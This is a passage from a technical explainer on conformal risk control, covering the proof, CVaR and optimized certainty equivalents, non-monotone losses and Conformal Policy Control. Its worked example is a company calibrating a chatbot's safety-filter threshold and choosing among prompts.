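Suppose the chosen prompt has an average loss of about 0.15, and the company adds a safety filter to reduce this to 0.10. The filter gives each draft answer a danger score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 1 − λ, the filter withholds the answer and passes the query to an employee. A withheld answer has a loss of 0, and any other answer keeps the loss the reviewers gave it. The reviewers rate each of the 1,000 draft answers once, and those ratings, together with the danger scores, determine the loss Lᵢ(λ) of every query at every threshold.

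In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues require four things:

- **A monotone loss.** On every single query, Lᵢ(λ) never rises as λ grows. Where it jumps, it takes the lower value at the jump itself.
- **An upper limit.** No loss exceeds a known number B, here 1.
- **A safe setting.** At the most conservative threshold, λ_max, every loss is at most α. The filter meets this condition because at λ = 1 it withholds everything.
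- **Exchangeability.** The n calibration examples and the next example are exchangeable.

The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average calibration loss. If no λ qualifies, it uses λ_max. The left-hand side is the average loss after adding one imaginary query with the worst possible loss. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the total loss on the calibration set can be at most 1,001 × 0.10 − 1 = 99.1. If the total is 99.6 at λ = 0.30 and 98.9 at λ = 0.31, and the thresholds come in steps of 0.01, the company deploys 0.31. The medical summarizer *CARE* sets its hallucination threshold in this way, also in steps of 0.01.

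### The proof

The theorem is that E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, where λ̂ is the chosen threshold. The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold λ* that the company could choose only if it already knew the loss on the next query. Let R*(λ) be the average loss over all n + 1 queries, including the next one. Then λ* is the smallest λ with R*(λ) ≤ α.

1. **λ* exists.** At λ_max every loss is at most α, so their average is too. This step uses the safe setting.
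2. **λ* ≤ λ̂.** The next loss is at most B, so R*(λ) is at most (n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1). Any λ that satisfies the company's rule therefore also satisfies R*(λ) ≤ α, and the smallest λ that does so cannot be larger than λ̂. If no λ satisfies the rule, λ̂ = λ_max, which is at least λ*.
3. **Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ*).** A larger threshold never increases the loss on any query. This is where monotonicity enters.
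4. **E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α.** The value of λ* depends on the n + 1 queries but not on their order. By exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to be the one that came last. Given the whole collection, the expected value of Lₙ₊₁(λ*) is therefore the plain average R*(λ*), which is at most α. Averaging over all possible collections preserves the inequality.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the result. Step 4 would not work for λ̂ directly, because λ̂ depends on which query is last and therefore excluded from the calibration set.

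*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotonicity ensures that leaving one example out of the calibration does not increase the average loss on the left-out examples, and exchangeability turns this stability into a bound on the expected loss for the next example. Only the first part needs an ordered family. Without an ordered family, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, as the next section explains.

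### Conformal prediction as a special case

Suppose every loss is 0 or 1. Each query then has a critical value sᵢ, the smallest λ at which its loss is 0, and the calibration average R̂(λ) is the share of queries with sᵢ above λ. The rule reduces to choosing the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest critical value. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, this is the 901st smallest.

Conformal prediction sets its threshold this way. Its score sᵢ measures how poorly the true answer fits the model's prediction, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most λ̂, and the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer. If no two scores are equal, the next score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 100/1,001, or 9.99%.

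In a 2021 appendix, Bates and colleagues had already applied the same quantile to any monotone loss that takes only the values 0 and 1, whether the threshold controls a prediction set or some other kind of output. The proof above also covers graded losses unchanged, which the argument about rankings does not, because a query with a loss of 0.3 is neither a hit nor a miss.

### Comparison with high-probability bounds

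The conformal rule is equivalent to R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n. A high-probability rule has the same form but subtracts a larger margin from α. For n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and B = 1, the conformal margin is 0.0009, so the rule accepts an average loss of up to 0.0991. Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.0387, which lowers the limit to 0.061.

The table shows the largest number of failures a threshold can have and still qualify. The high-probability methods need no correction for the number of thresholds here, because fixed-sequence testing applies.

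| Queries | Conformal | Exact binomial, δ = 0.05 | Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4 | none qualifies |
| 1,000 | 99 | 84 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 950 | 877 |

The conformal margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the others shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With no failures, the conformal rule can accept a threshold after 9 queries, compared with 29 for the exact binomial test and 150 for Hoeffding's inequality.

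The rule can be this lenient because its guarantee does not apply to the particular calibration set that the company drew. As the first section showed for pass/fail losses without ties, with 1,000 queries and a 10% target, the true risk exceeds 10% after about 48% of calibrations and exceeds 11.6% after 5% of them.

The two guarantees have several names. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses the terms "marginal risk control" and "risk controlling prediction", and compares the second to the older tolerance regions. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls the high-probability form a "calibration-conditional certificate".

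The choice between the binomial and conformal cutoffs depends on how often the user calibrates. A firm that sets thresholds for hundreds of products, each with its own calibration data, can reasonably care about the average over calibrations, since cautious thresholds offset unlucky ones. The company calibrates only once, so it needs the binomial cutoff of 84 failures rather than the conformal cutoff of 99.

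### How close the risk comes to the limit

A rule could satisfy the theorem by withholding every answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also prove a lower limit,

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1),

under three further conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the losses cannot be negative, and no threshold fixed in advance can have a positive probability of being a point where a loss jumps.

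The slack has two sources, each contributing at most B/(n + 1). First, the rule assumes that the next loss is B when it may be 0. Second, the average loss can fall in steps as λ grows, so it may drop from just above the limit to somewhat below it. Under the third condition, the losses of two queries almost never jump at the same threshold, so each step comes from a single query. The factor of 2 cannot be improved for monotone losses in general, but it is 1 for conformal prediction.

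The third condition fails if the filter gives only five different danger scores. Moving from one score to the next might then cut the average loss from 0.14 to 0.03, and the company would have to accept 0.03. The proof also requires the least conservative threshold to break the limit, a condition that the theorem does not list. If the loss is 0 on every query at every threshold, the expected loss is 0, however large α is.

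The same paper tests the method on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data:

| Task | n | α | α − 2B/(n + 1) | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking polyps in images of the gut | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0980 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0995 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Placing an image in a tree of categories | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
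| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2992 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

The mean risks lie between the lower limit and α, as the theory predicts, but the risks from individual calibrations often fall outside that range. If the measured risks are roughly normal, about 45% of the splits in the polyp experiment and 49% in the question-answering experiment had a measured risk above α. A hospital that calibrated the polyp model once would have close to an even chance of missing more than 10% of polyp pixels on its test images, though it would rarely exceed 10% by much.

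The question-answering task is the closest of the four to a chatbot. The model searched Wikipedia for passages, extracted several hundred candidate answers and returned every candidate whose score passed a threshold. The loss was 1 minus the best F1 score in the returned set, where F1 measures the word overlap between a candidate and a reference answer. Adding candidates can't lower the best F1 score, so the loss is monotone. The guarantee is less useful to a user because it covers only the best answer in the list, and the user isn't told which one that is. A correct answer can also get a low F1 score if it uses different words from the reference.

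A valid threshold can still produce many false positives. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to the same polyp model with a limit of 1% on missed polyp pixels. The model met the limit but marked 84% of the healthy pixels as polyp. Fine-tuning the model with the calibration step built into training, then using fresh data for the final calibration, reduced this to 47%. With a 10% limit, the same change reduced the share from 26% to 15%.

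### Quantiles and several limits

The theorem concerns an expected loss, but it also covers quantiles. As before, limiting the β-quantile to α means limiting the probability of a loss above α to 1 − β. That probability is the expected value of an indicator loss, which is 1 if Lᵢ(λ) > α and 0 otherwise. If Lᵢ never rises with λ, the indicator never rises either, so the company can apply the rule to the indicator with B = 1 and a limit of 1 − β.

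Suppose the company wants the 0.95 quantile to be at most 0.5. With 1,000 queries, a threshold qualifies if at most 49 losses are above 0.5. The high-probability test in the section on quantiles allowed 38.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to meet several limits at once. The company computes a threshold for each loss and deploys the largest. If the limit on the average loss requires λ = 0.31 and the limit on the quantile requires 0.36, it deploys 0.36. Raising the threshold never increases either loss, so each stays within its limit in expectation, and the company doesn't need to correct for the number of limits. The same method can't limit the share of harmless answers that the filter withholds, because that share rises with λ.

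To account for differences in wording, the company could instead score the answers to ten paraphrases of each query and use the largest loss. The largest of several monotone losses is still monotone, so the rule then limits the expected value of this largest loss.

### Why CVaR was harder

In 2022 the same paper left the conditional value at risk (CVaR) as an open problem. The difficulty appears in step 4 of the proof, which replaces the expected loss on the next query with an average over all n + 1 queries. This works when each query's contribution doesn't depend on the other queries. But whether a loss of 0.4 belongs to the worst 5% depends on all the other losses, so the CVaR is not the expected value of a fixed score for each query.

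Yeh and colleagues found a way around this in October 2025. They start from the formula in the section on quantiles, which expresses the CVaR as the smallest value, over all ρ, of an ordinary average. Their method works as follows:

1. Fix a value of ρ without using the calibration set.
2. Replace each loss with L̃ᵢ(λ) = ρ + max(Lᵢ(λ) − ρ, 0)/(1 − β), and replace B with B̃ = ρ + (B − ρ)/(1 − β).
3. Apply the conformal rule to the new losses.

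The new losses are still monotone and bounded, so the original theorem gives E[L̃ₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. The CVaR of the next loss is the minimum of this expected value over all ρ, so it is also at most α. This CVaR is taken over the randomness of both the calibration set and the next query. The bound on it implies that the CVaR averaged over calibration sets is at most α.

Suppose a threshold leaves a loss of 0.08 on all 1,000 queries, and the company chose ρ = 0.08 and β = 0.95. Then B̃ = 18.48, and the left-hand side of the rule is (80 + 18.48)/1,001 = 0.098, so the threshold qualifies at α = 0.10. For the same losses, no high-probability bound with δ = 0.05 can be below about 0.135, as shown in the section on quantiles. The imaginary extra query adds 0.018 to the average instead of 0.001, because any loss in the worst 5% counts 20 times as much.

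The choice of ρ can matter a lot. The same data give 0.29 with ρ = 0.07 and 0.108 with ρ = 0.09, so the threshold would fail in both cases. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing the ρ that works best on separate data, such as the training set.

The same argument covers every *optimized certainty equivalent*, a family of risk measures of the form

R[L] = min over ρ of { ρ + E[φ(L − ρ)] },

where φ is a convex function that never decreases, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0 (or, if it has a kink there, a range of slopes that includes 1). Taking φ(x) = x gives the average loss and recovers the original method, while φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1 − β) gives the CVaR. Other choices of φ give the entropic risk, which weights large losses exponentially, and a measure that combines the mean and the variance.

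Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR control on a simulated battery operator, who predicts electricity prices for the next 24 hours and decides when to charge and discharge. Here λ scales the size of the trades, so larger values are riskier. With a limit of 10, the CVaR on test data averaged 8.1 at β = 0.95 and 6.6 at β = 0.99. Changing ρ by 10% in either direction made almost no difference, presumably because real trading losses are spread out, unlike the equal losses in the example above.

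Larger trades increase the loss on a bad day and the profit on a good one, so the losses do not all move in the same direction. The method still works for the CVaR if ρ is at least as large as any loss at the safest setting. A loss that falls as the trades grow then starts at or below ρ and stays there, so max(L − ρ, 0) is always 0. This relaxes monotonicity only slightly, since each loss must still move in only one direction.

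One weakness of the experiment is its upper limit on the loss, 100λ. Yeh and colleagues chose this limit because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. The theorem requires a limit that no future loss can exceed, and no sample can establish one, as explained in the section on the worst case. A sudden price spike could push the loss above 100λ.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the idea, using the same formula for data that arrive one at a time and may change adversarially. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, limit the same family of risks with high probability instead of in expectation.

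To control the CVaR and related measures, Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, weight each loss according to its rank in the loss distribution. In 1,000 simulated drives past a moving obstacle, their controller exceeded the risk limit in 6.0% of runs, against 52.9% for a method that relied on a biased prediction model. But the weights require the true loss distribution, which they estimated from 100 examples. Their proof does not account for errors in that estimate, so the method of Yeh and colleagues is the safer choice for a user who needs a distribution-free guarantee on the CVaR.

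### Using the unspent risk

Bai and Ramdas (October 2026) showed in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* that the original rule is often more cautious than its guarantee requires. They start from an exact test of validity, which hides each of n + 1 examples in turn, chooses a threshold from the other n, and records the loss on the hidden example. A procedure that ignores the order of its data satisfies the guarantee for every exchangeable distribution if and only if these n + 1 losses total at most (n + 1)α for every choice of examples.

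The total is usually smaller for the conformal rule. Bai and Ramdas divide the unused part equally among the n + 1 examples. They then lower the threshold as far as possible without raising the loss on any possible next example by more than its share. They call this step *recertification*.

They illustrate it with two kinds of example, which can stand for hard and easy queries. A hard query has a loss of 1 − λ, and an easy one has half that. If n = 2, α = 0.5 and both calibration queries are easy, the original rule chooses λ = 0.50. Yeh and colleagues had already allowed the upper limit B to shrink as λ grows, and replacing B = 1 with B = 1 − λ lowers the chosen λ to 0.25.

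Suppose the next query is hard. Hiding it gives a threshold of 0.25 and a loss of 0.75. Hiding either easy query leaves one hard and one easy query, which give a threshold of 0.40 and a loss of 0.30 each time. The three losses total 1.35, and the permitted total is 1.5, so the loss on each query may rise by 0.05 and the threshold can fall to 0.20. If the next query is easy, the constraint is looser. Repeating the step brings the threshold down toward 0.125.

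For any calibration set, the new threshold is never more conservative than the original, and the guarantee still holds after any number of rounds. If the losses are convex in λ and λ can take any value in an interval, the rounds converge to a rule with the property that any other valid rule of the same type that is less conservative for one calibration set is more conservative for another.

Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, which are divided into 20 groups of five. For each image, the system could name one class, a group of five or all 100, depending on the classifier's confidence. The loss measured how far the prediction was from one that contained the true class. The results are averages over 300 splits, each with only 50 calibration images. The improved rule used 500 rounds.

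| Limit α | Risk, original rule | Risk, improved rule | Classes named, original rule | Classes named, improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22% | 1.81% | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 4.80% | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 10% | 9.05% | 9.88% | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| 15% | 14.21% | 14.95% | 10.8 | 8.9 |

At the 15% limit, predictions became 17% smaller. One round achieved 10 to 26% of the final gain in the accuracy and detail of the predictions, while 50 rounds achieved at least 95%. The full 500 rounds took between 3 and 140 milliseconds per image.

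In a second version, every image received the same level of detail, and most of the gain came from the shrinking upper limit. With 50 images and α = 2%, the original rule permits a total loss of only 51 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.02, so it returned 99.5 classes on average. The shrinking limit reduced this average to 78.0, and recertification did not reduce it further.

The company would gain little from either refinement. When the lower limit on the expected loss applies, the original rule keeps that loss within 2/(n + 1) of the target, which is 3.9 percentage points for 50 queries and 0.2 for 1,000. The company's filter also can't use a shrinking upper limit, because any answer that gets through could have a loss of 1.

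Recertification also requires checking every possible next example, which is easy with 100 classes but harder when danger scores and reviewers' scores can take any value. Because the improved threshold is never higher than the original, the risk after each calibration is at least as large as before. The method uses up slack in the average risk, so it can raise the chance that a particular calibration ends with risk above α but never lower it.

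## Configurations that cannot be ordered from risky to safe

Conformal risk control can set a filter threshold because a stricter filter never increases the loss on any query. A list of 20 prompts has no such order. The company would have to arrange the prompts so that each one does at least as well as the one before it on every query. Even a cautious prompt and a lax one cannot be ordered this way if each fails on a query that the other handles well, because the loss rises on one of those queries whichever prompt comes first.

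A single threshold can have the same problem. Suppose the company wants to limit the share of bad answers among those its filter lets through. Withholding one more answer lowers this share if the answer is bad and raises it if the answer is good.

### A counterexample

Suppose each of 1,000 configurations fails on half of all queries, independently of the others. The company has n = 10 calibration queries and a limit of α = 0.2. If no configuration qualifies, an employee answers every query, with a loss of 0.

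The conformal rule deploys the first configuration on the list for which (total loss + 1)/11 is at most 0.2. The total loss can therefore be at most 1.2, so a configuration qualifies if it has at most one failure. Each configuration has a probability of (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, of qualifying. The probability that none of the 1,000 qualifies is (1 − 11/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00002. The rule therefore almost always deploys a configuration with a risk of 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

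Step 3 of the proof in the previous section fails here, because a configuration further down the list can have a higher loss on the next query.

Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general form of this example alongside the conformal theorem. If each of m configurations fails with probability p and qualifies with probability q, the expected loss is

p·(1 − (1 − q)^m).

With enough configurations, the probability that at least one qualifies can get arbitrarily close to 1, but the list may have to be very long. At p = 0.9 and n = 10, an even chance requires about 76 million configurations.

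The expected loss depends on how the number of configurations, m, compares with the number of calibration queries, n. In the original example, which has 10 calibration queries, the expected loss stays below 0.2 for lists of up to 47 configurations. With 25 queries, it is 0.18 even for all 1,000. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the rule becomes safe in this example once n is large compared with ln m/(p − α)².

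With 1,000 queries and α = 0.10, a prompt that fails half the time has practically no chance of qualifying. The danger comes from prompts with failure rates slightly above α. Suppose 19 prompts each fail independently on 11.3% of queries, and the company falls back on a twentieth prompt, which fails on exactly 10%, if none of them qualifies. The conformal rule deploys one of the 19 about 82% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.111, which is above α.

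### Replacing each loss by its maximum

The most direct repair is to force the losses to be monotone. Put the configurations in any order fixed in advance, ending with a safe one, and replace each loss by the largest loss on the same query at that position or later:

L̃ᵢ(λ) = max over λ′ ≥ λ of Lᵢ(λ′).

The new losses L̃ᵢ never rise along the list, so the conformal theorem applies to them. Since L̃ᵢ is never below the original loss Lᵢ, the guarantee also holds for Lᵢ.

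This adjustment can exclude many safe configurations. Suppose each of the 20 prompts fails on 4% of queries, independently, and an employee is the last option. The adjusted risk is 4% for the last prompt, 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% for the one before it, and 11.5% for the one before that. At α = 0.10 the company could usually consider only the last two prompts, although all 20 are well within the limit. A single bad prompt near the end of the list would rule out every prompt before it. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the method only for losses that are already close to monotone.

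A milder version applies the maximum to the average loss instead of to each query's loss. The company moves through the list from the safe end toward the risky end and stops just before the first configuration whose average loss is too high. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* uses this idea to decide which of a language model's answers to accept.

 This avoids isolated thresholds that look acceptable only because of random fluctuations, as that 2026 paper explains.

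In 2022 the milder version had a guarantee only in the limit as n grows, and nobody knew whether it also held in finite samples. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does not hold in general. Suppose, for example, that the safe option has a loss of 0.0991 on every query, which just qualifies with 1,000 queries and α = 0.10, and the only other option is a prompt that fails on 10.7% of queries. The prompt qualifies about 22% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.1009, which is above α.

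The excess is tiny here, and Prinster and colleagues bound it under two conditions. If no loss changes by more than K per unit of the threshold, and replacing one calibration example moves the chosen threshold by at most ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. They tested the method on medical answers from the long-outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo by removing claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits, the average loss stayed at or below each target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as monotonizing the losses or using Learn then Test, often many more. But the theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the loss jumps whenever a claim is removed and so fails the first condition.

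### Paying for the search

Another repair leaves the losses alone and allows for the fact that the company has searched a finite list. Let G be the largest amount by which any of the m candidates' true risks exceeds its calibration average. By Hoeffding's lemma, for any positive η,

exp(η·E[G]) ≤ E[exp(ηG)] ≤ m·exp(η²/(8n)).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives E[G] ≤ ln m/η + η/(8n). The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8n·ln m), where

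E[G] ≤ √( ln m / (2n) ).

For 20 prompts and 1,000 queries, this is 0.039, which equals Hoeffding's margin for one prompt at δ = 0.05 because 1/δ is also 20. If the company deploys only prompts with an average loss of at most 0.061, the expected loss is therefore at most about 0.10. This holds however the company chooses among the qualifying prompts, so it can pick the most helpful one, and the list needs no order. The argument requires a fallback that is known to be safe. It also requires independent queries, whereas the conformal theorem requires only exchangeable ones.

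Aldirawi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the conformal rule, with an excess of at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n·ln(2m)) ).

This is 0.049 for the company, compared with 0.039 for the simplest bound. About 0.004 of the difference arises because the proof bounds errors in both directions, although only underestimates of the risk can do harm. The other 0.006 is the second term, which comes from averaging over the possible sizes of the error. An earlier bound by Angelopoulos gives 0.069, because it counts the loss as 1 whenever any average is too low by more than a fixed amount. All three bounds grow with the number of candidates, m, only through a logarithm, so going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the simplest one from 0.039 to 0.059.

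Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the conformal rule cannot do much better in general. For any α and large enough n, its expected loss exceeds α by at least a constant times √(ln m/n) under some distributions, as long as ln m is at most n. Their construction resembles the example with 19 prompts at 11.3%, where the excess was 0.011. The result applies only to this rule, and a different one might do better.

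To bring the expected loss back to α, the adjusted conformal rule uses a limit of α minus the excess. In a test on COCO photographs, the adjusted and unadjusted rules chose among 200 detection thresholds with 2,500 calibration images and α = 0.33. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists. The unadjusted rule's average risk was already close to the 0.33 target. The adjusted rule lowered the average to about 0.31 but increased the number of detections per image from 5.1 to 8.7. With monotonized losses, there were 12.6 detections per image.

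Aldirawi and colleagues emphasize that the adjustment reduced the share of splits with measured risk above 0.33 from 48% to about 1%. A guarantee in expectation doesn't limit this share, so the 48% isn't evidence that the unadjusted rule failed. The exact guarantee for the adjusted rule also requires the safest threshold to have a risk below the adjusted limit of about 0.29. That threshold's measured risk was about 0.32, so the condition probably did not hold.

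### Stability

The bounds above assume worst-case behavior by the search. Angelopoulos showed in February 2026 that the risk guarantee depends on how much any one example affects the choice of configuration.

Let A be the procedure that the company applies to its n calibration examples, and let A* be a reference procedure that it could apply only if it also had the next example. Neither may depend on the order of the data. Take all n + 1 examples, leave each one out in turn, run A on the rest, and record the loss on the example left out. If the expected average of these losses exceeds the expected average loss under A* by at most γ, then A is γ-stable with respect to A*. The theorem states that if A is γ-stable and A* has an expected loss of at most α − γ, then

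E[ Lₙ₊₁(A) ] ≤ α.

In the proof, exchangeability makes the next example equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected loss of A on it equals the expected average of the left-out losses. By stability, that average is at most γ above the average for A*, which is at most α − γ.

This argument doesn't require an order, a single threshold or even a bounded loss. For monotone losses, γ is 0 and the theorem reduces to conformal risk control. In the counterexample with 1,000 configurations, γ must be at least 0.3, because the reference procedure keeps the loss at 0.2 or less and the actual expected loss is 0.5. Leaving out one query in that example can switch the choice to an unrelated configuration.

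Angelopoulos analyzes *selective classification*, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The aim is to limit the error rate among the answers it gives. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a withheld answer α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among the given answers is at most α. Raising the threshold withholds more answers, which changes the loss from 1 to α for wrong answers and from 0 to α for correct ones, so the loss is not monotone.

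Rank the examples by confidence, and let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves when one example is left out. The procedure is then γ-stable with

γ = 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, each place adds 0.0018 to γ, so an average K of 5 gives γ = 0.009. Converting γ to an error rate requires dividing it by the share of queries that the model answers, a step missing from the printed corollary. If the model answers half of all queries, the error rate could reach 11.8%. K tends to be small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and can be large when the error rate stays near α over a wide range of thresholds.

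In practice γ is unknown, so Angelopoulos estimates it by averaging the gap between A and A* over many random draws of n + 1 examples, with replacement, from the calibration set. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error limit, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy on the answered images was just under 90% without a correction and just over 90% with it. Learn then Test at δ = 0.10 was much more conservative. For a model that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit on the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, the estimate was 0.00007.

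These estimates have no proven guarantee, as Angelopoulos acknowledges, so the corrected method is not distribution-free in the sense used so far. The company should be especially wary of using it to choose from a list of prompts. If two prompts are close to the limit, a few queries can decide which one the rule deploys, and an estimate of γ from the same queries may miss this. The method is better suited to smooth losses and well-ranked thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) adapts the selective-classification argument to thresholds for changing an existing decision policy.

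### Conformal Policy Control

The company can sometimes construct an ordered family of configurations when it doesn't already have one. Suppose it has used one prompt for a year and knows that the prompt's risk is below α. A new prompt is more helpful, but its risk is unknown. Prinster and colleagues construct a range of systems between the two and use data from the old one to decide how far to move toward the new one.

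They describe each system as a *policy*, which gives the probability of every possible answer a to a query x. Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the new one. For a cap c, the intermediate policy is

π_c(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), c·π₀(a | x) ),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. An answer that the new policy favors much more strongly than the safe one has its probability cut.

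Suppose a query has three possible answers, and only the third is harmful:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| c = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| c = 2 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| New policy | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a cap of 8 or more gives the new one. To produce an answer at c = 2, the company can draw one from the new policy, accept it with probability min(1, c·π₀/π), and draw again if it is rejected. The company would always accept the first two answers and would accept the harmful one a quarter of the time.

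The calibration for a single change of policy works as follows:

1. Collect answers from the safe policy and score their losses.
2. For a small cap c, weight each loss by π_c/π₀, which is how much more or less likely the intermediate policy was to give that answer.
3. Add an imaginary answer with the maximum loss and the largest possible weight, and compute the weighted average.
4. If the average is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Stop at the first cap that fails and deploy the one before it.

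The loss of a given answer doesn't depend on the cap c, and the risk doesn't necessarily rise with c, so the guarantee relies on stability. If replacing one calibration example changes the chosen cap by at most a fraction ε on average, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where B is the largest possible loss. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. The way the cap limits the policy provides the smoothness required for the proof, so the user doesn't have to assume anything about how the losses vary.

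Prinster and colleagues used the method to control a small language model that proposed strings of 32 symbols, a stand-in for protein design. Without control, the share of invalid strings rose above 80% over several rounds of training. The caps kept this share near the chosen limit. Moderate limits, above 0.6, also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model made fewer wasted attempts. After several rounds, the exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

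A company with a chatbot would also need the probability of each complete answer under both prompts, which a provider may not reveal. These probabilities can differ enormously for long answers. If the new prompt makes each token (a word or part of a word) 5% more likely, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A cap low enough to pass calibration might then leave the chatbot behaving much as it did before.

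### When to use hypothesis testing instead

For 20 unrelated prompts, hypothesis testing is usually the better choice. The table shows how many failures in 1,000 queries a prompt may have at α = 0.10. The row for exact binomial tails is derived in the same way as the simple search bound, but with the binomial distribution in place of Hoeffding's inequality.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Failures allowed |
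|---|---|---|
| Conformal rule, ordered thresholds only | In expectation | 99 |
| Search correction with exact binomial tails | In expectation | about 80 |
| Learn then Test, exact binomial with Bonferroni | High probability, δ = 0.05 | 73 |
| Simple search correction, √(ln m/(2n)) | In expectation | about 60 |
| Aldirawi and colleagues | In expectation | 50 |
| Angelopoulos, bound for a finite list | In expectation | 30 |

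If the configurations cannot be ordered, accepting a weaker guarantee in expectation allows the company at most about seven more failures than Learn then Test does, and the published corrections are stricter than its test. Learn then Test is also valid without a safe fallback, because it can certify nothing. For a range of thresholds, the company can use fixed-sequence testing, which does not require a monotone risk, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*

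The methods in this section suit narrower cases. Monotonized losses work well when reversals are rare, for example when a stricter filter only occasionally makes an answer worse. A stability correction is reasonable for a smooth loss with one threshold, if the user calibrates often and can accept an estimated γ. Conformal Policy Control is suited to changing gradually from a trusted system whose output probabilities are available.

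The company can also avoid the problem by splitting its data. It can choose a prompt by any method using 500 queries, then set that prompt's filter threshold with the conformal rule using the other 500. Once the prompt is fixed, the thresholds have a natural order, and the expected loss is at most 0.10 with no correction for the 20 prompts.

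## Guarantees for open-ended text

After choosing a prompt and adding a filter, the company may want a more specific guarantee that the chatbot's answers are correct. For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction can test every possible answer and return the ones that fit. Free text has too many possible answers to test this way, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. Many of those strings can be correct, because different wordings can mean the same thing, such as "you have 30 days" and "returns close 30 days after delivery". Calibration therefore needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is acceptable, and any guarantee applies only to what that rule measures. For some questions, the model may also never produce a correct answer, however many times the company samples.

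Researchers have proposed returning several sampled answers, deleting doubtful claims, declining to answer, and screening answers for harm.

### Sets of sampled answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of all possible answers with a growing set of samples. For each query, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model's own probability for it, adjusted for length, is below λ₂, or if its wording overlaps with an answer already in the set by more than λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
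3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached λ₃, or after 20 draws. Otherwise return to step 1.

A configuration is one choice of the three thresholds. Its loss on a query is 1 if the set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. Quach and colleagues test a finite grid of configurations with exact binomial p-values and Pareto testing, which gives a high-probability guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, at least a fraction 1 − α of new queries get a set containing an acceptable answer. Among the certified configurations, they deploy the one that best balances set size against wasted draws.

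A stopping rule helps because queries differ in difficulty. If each draw is independently correct 40% of the time, five draws include a correct answer with 92% probability. If each draw is correct only 5% of the time, reaching 90% takes 45 draws.

The tests covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with 100 trials for each. The average loss never exceeded the limit. On the trivia questions, sets scored by the model's own probabilities were, on average, less than half as large as sets made by drawing a fixed number of answers. For the reports and summaries, which are longer, the set sizes were similar, but scoring a set by its best output wasted fewer draws.

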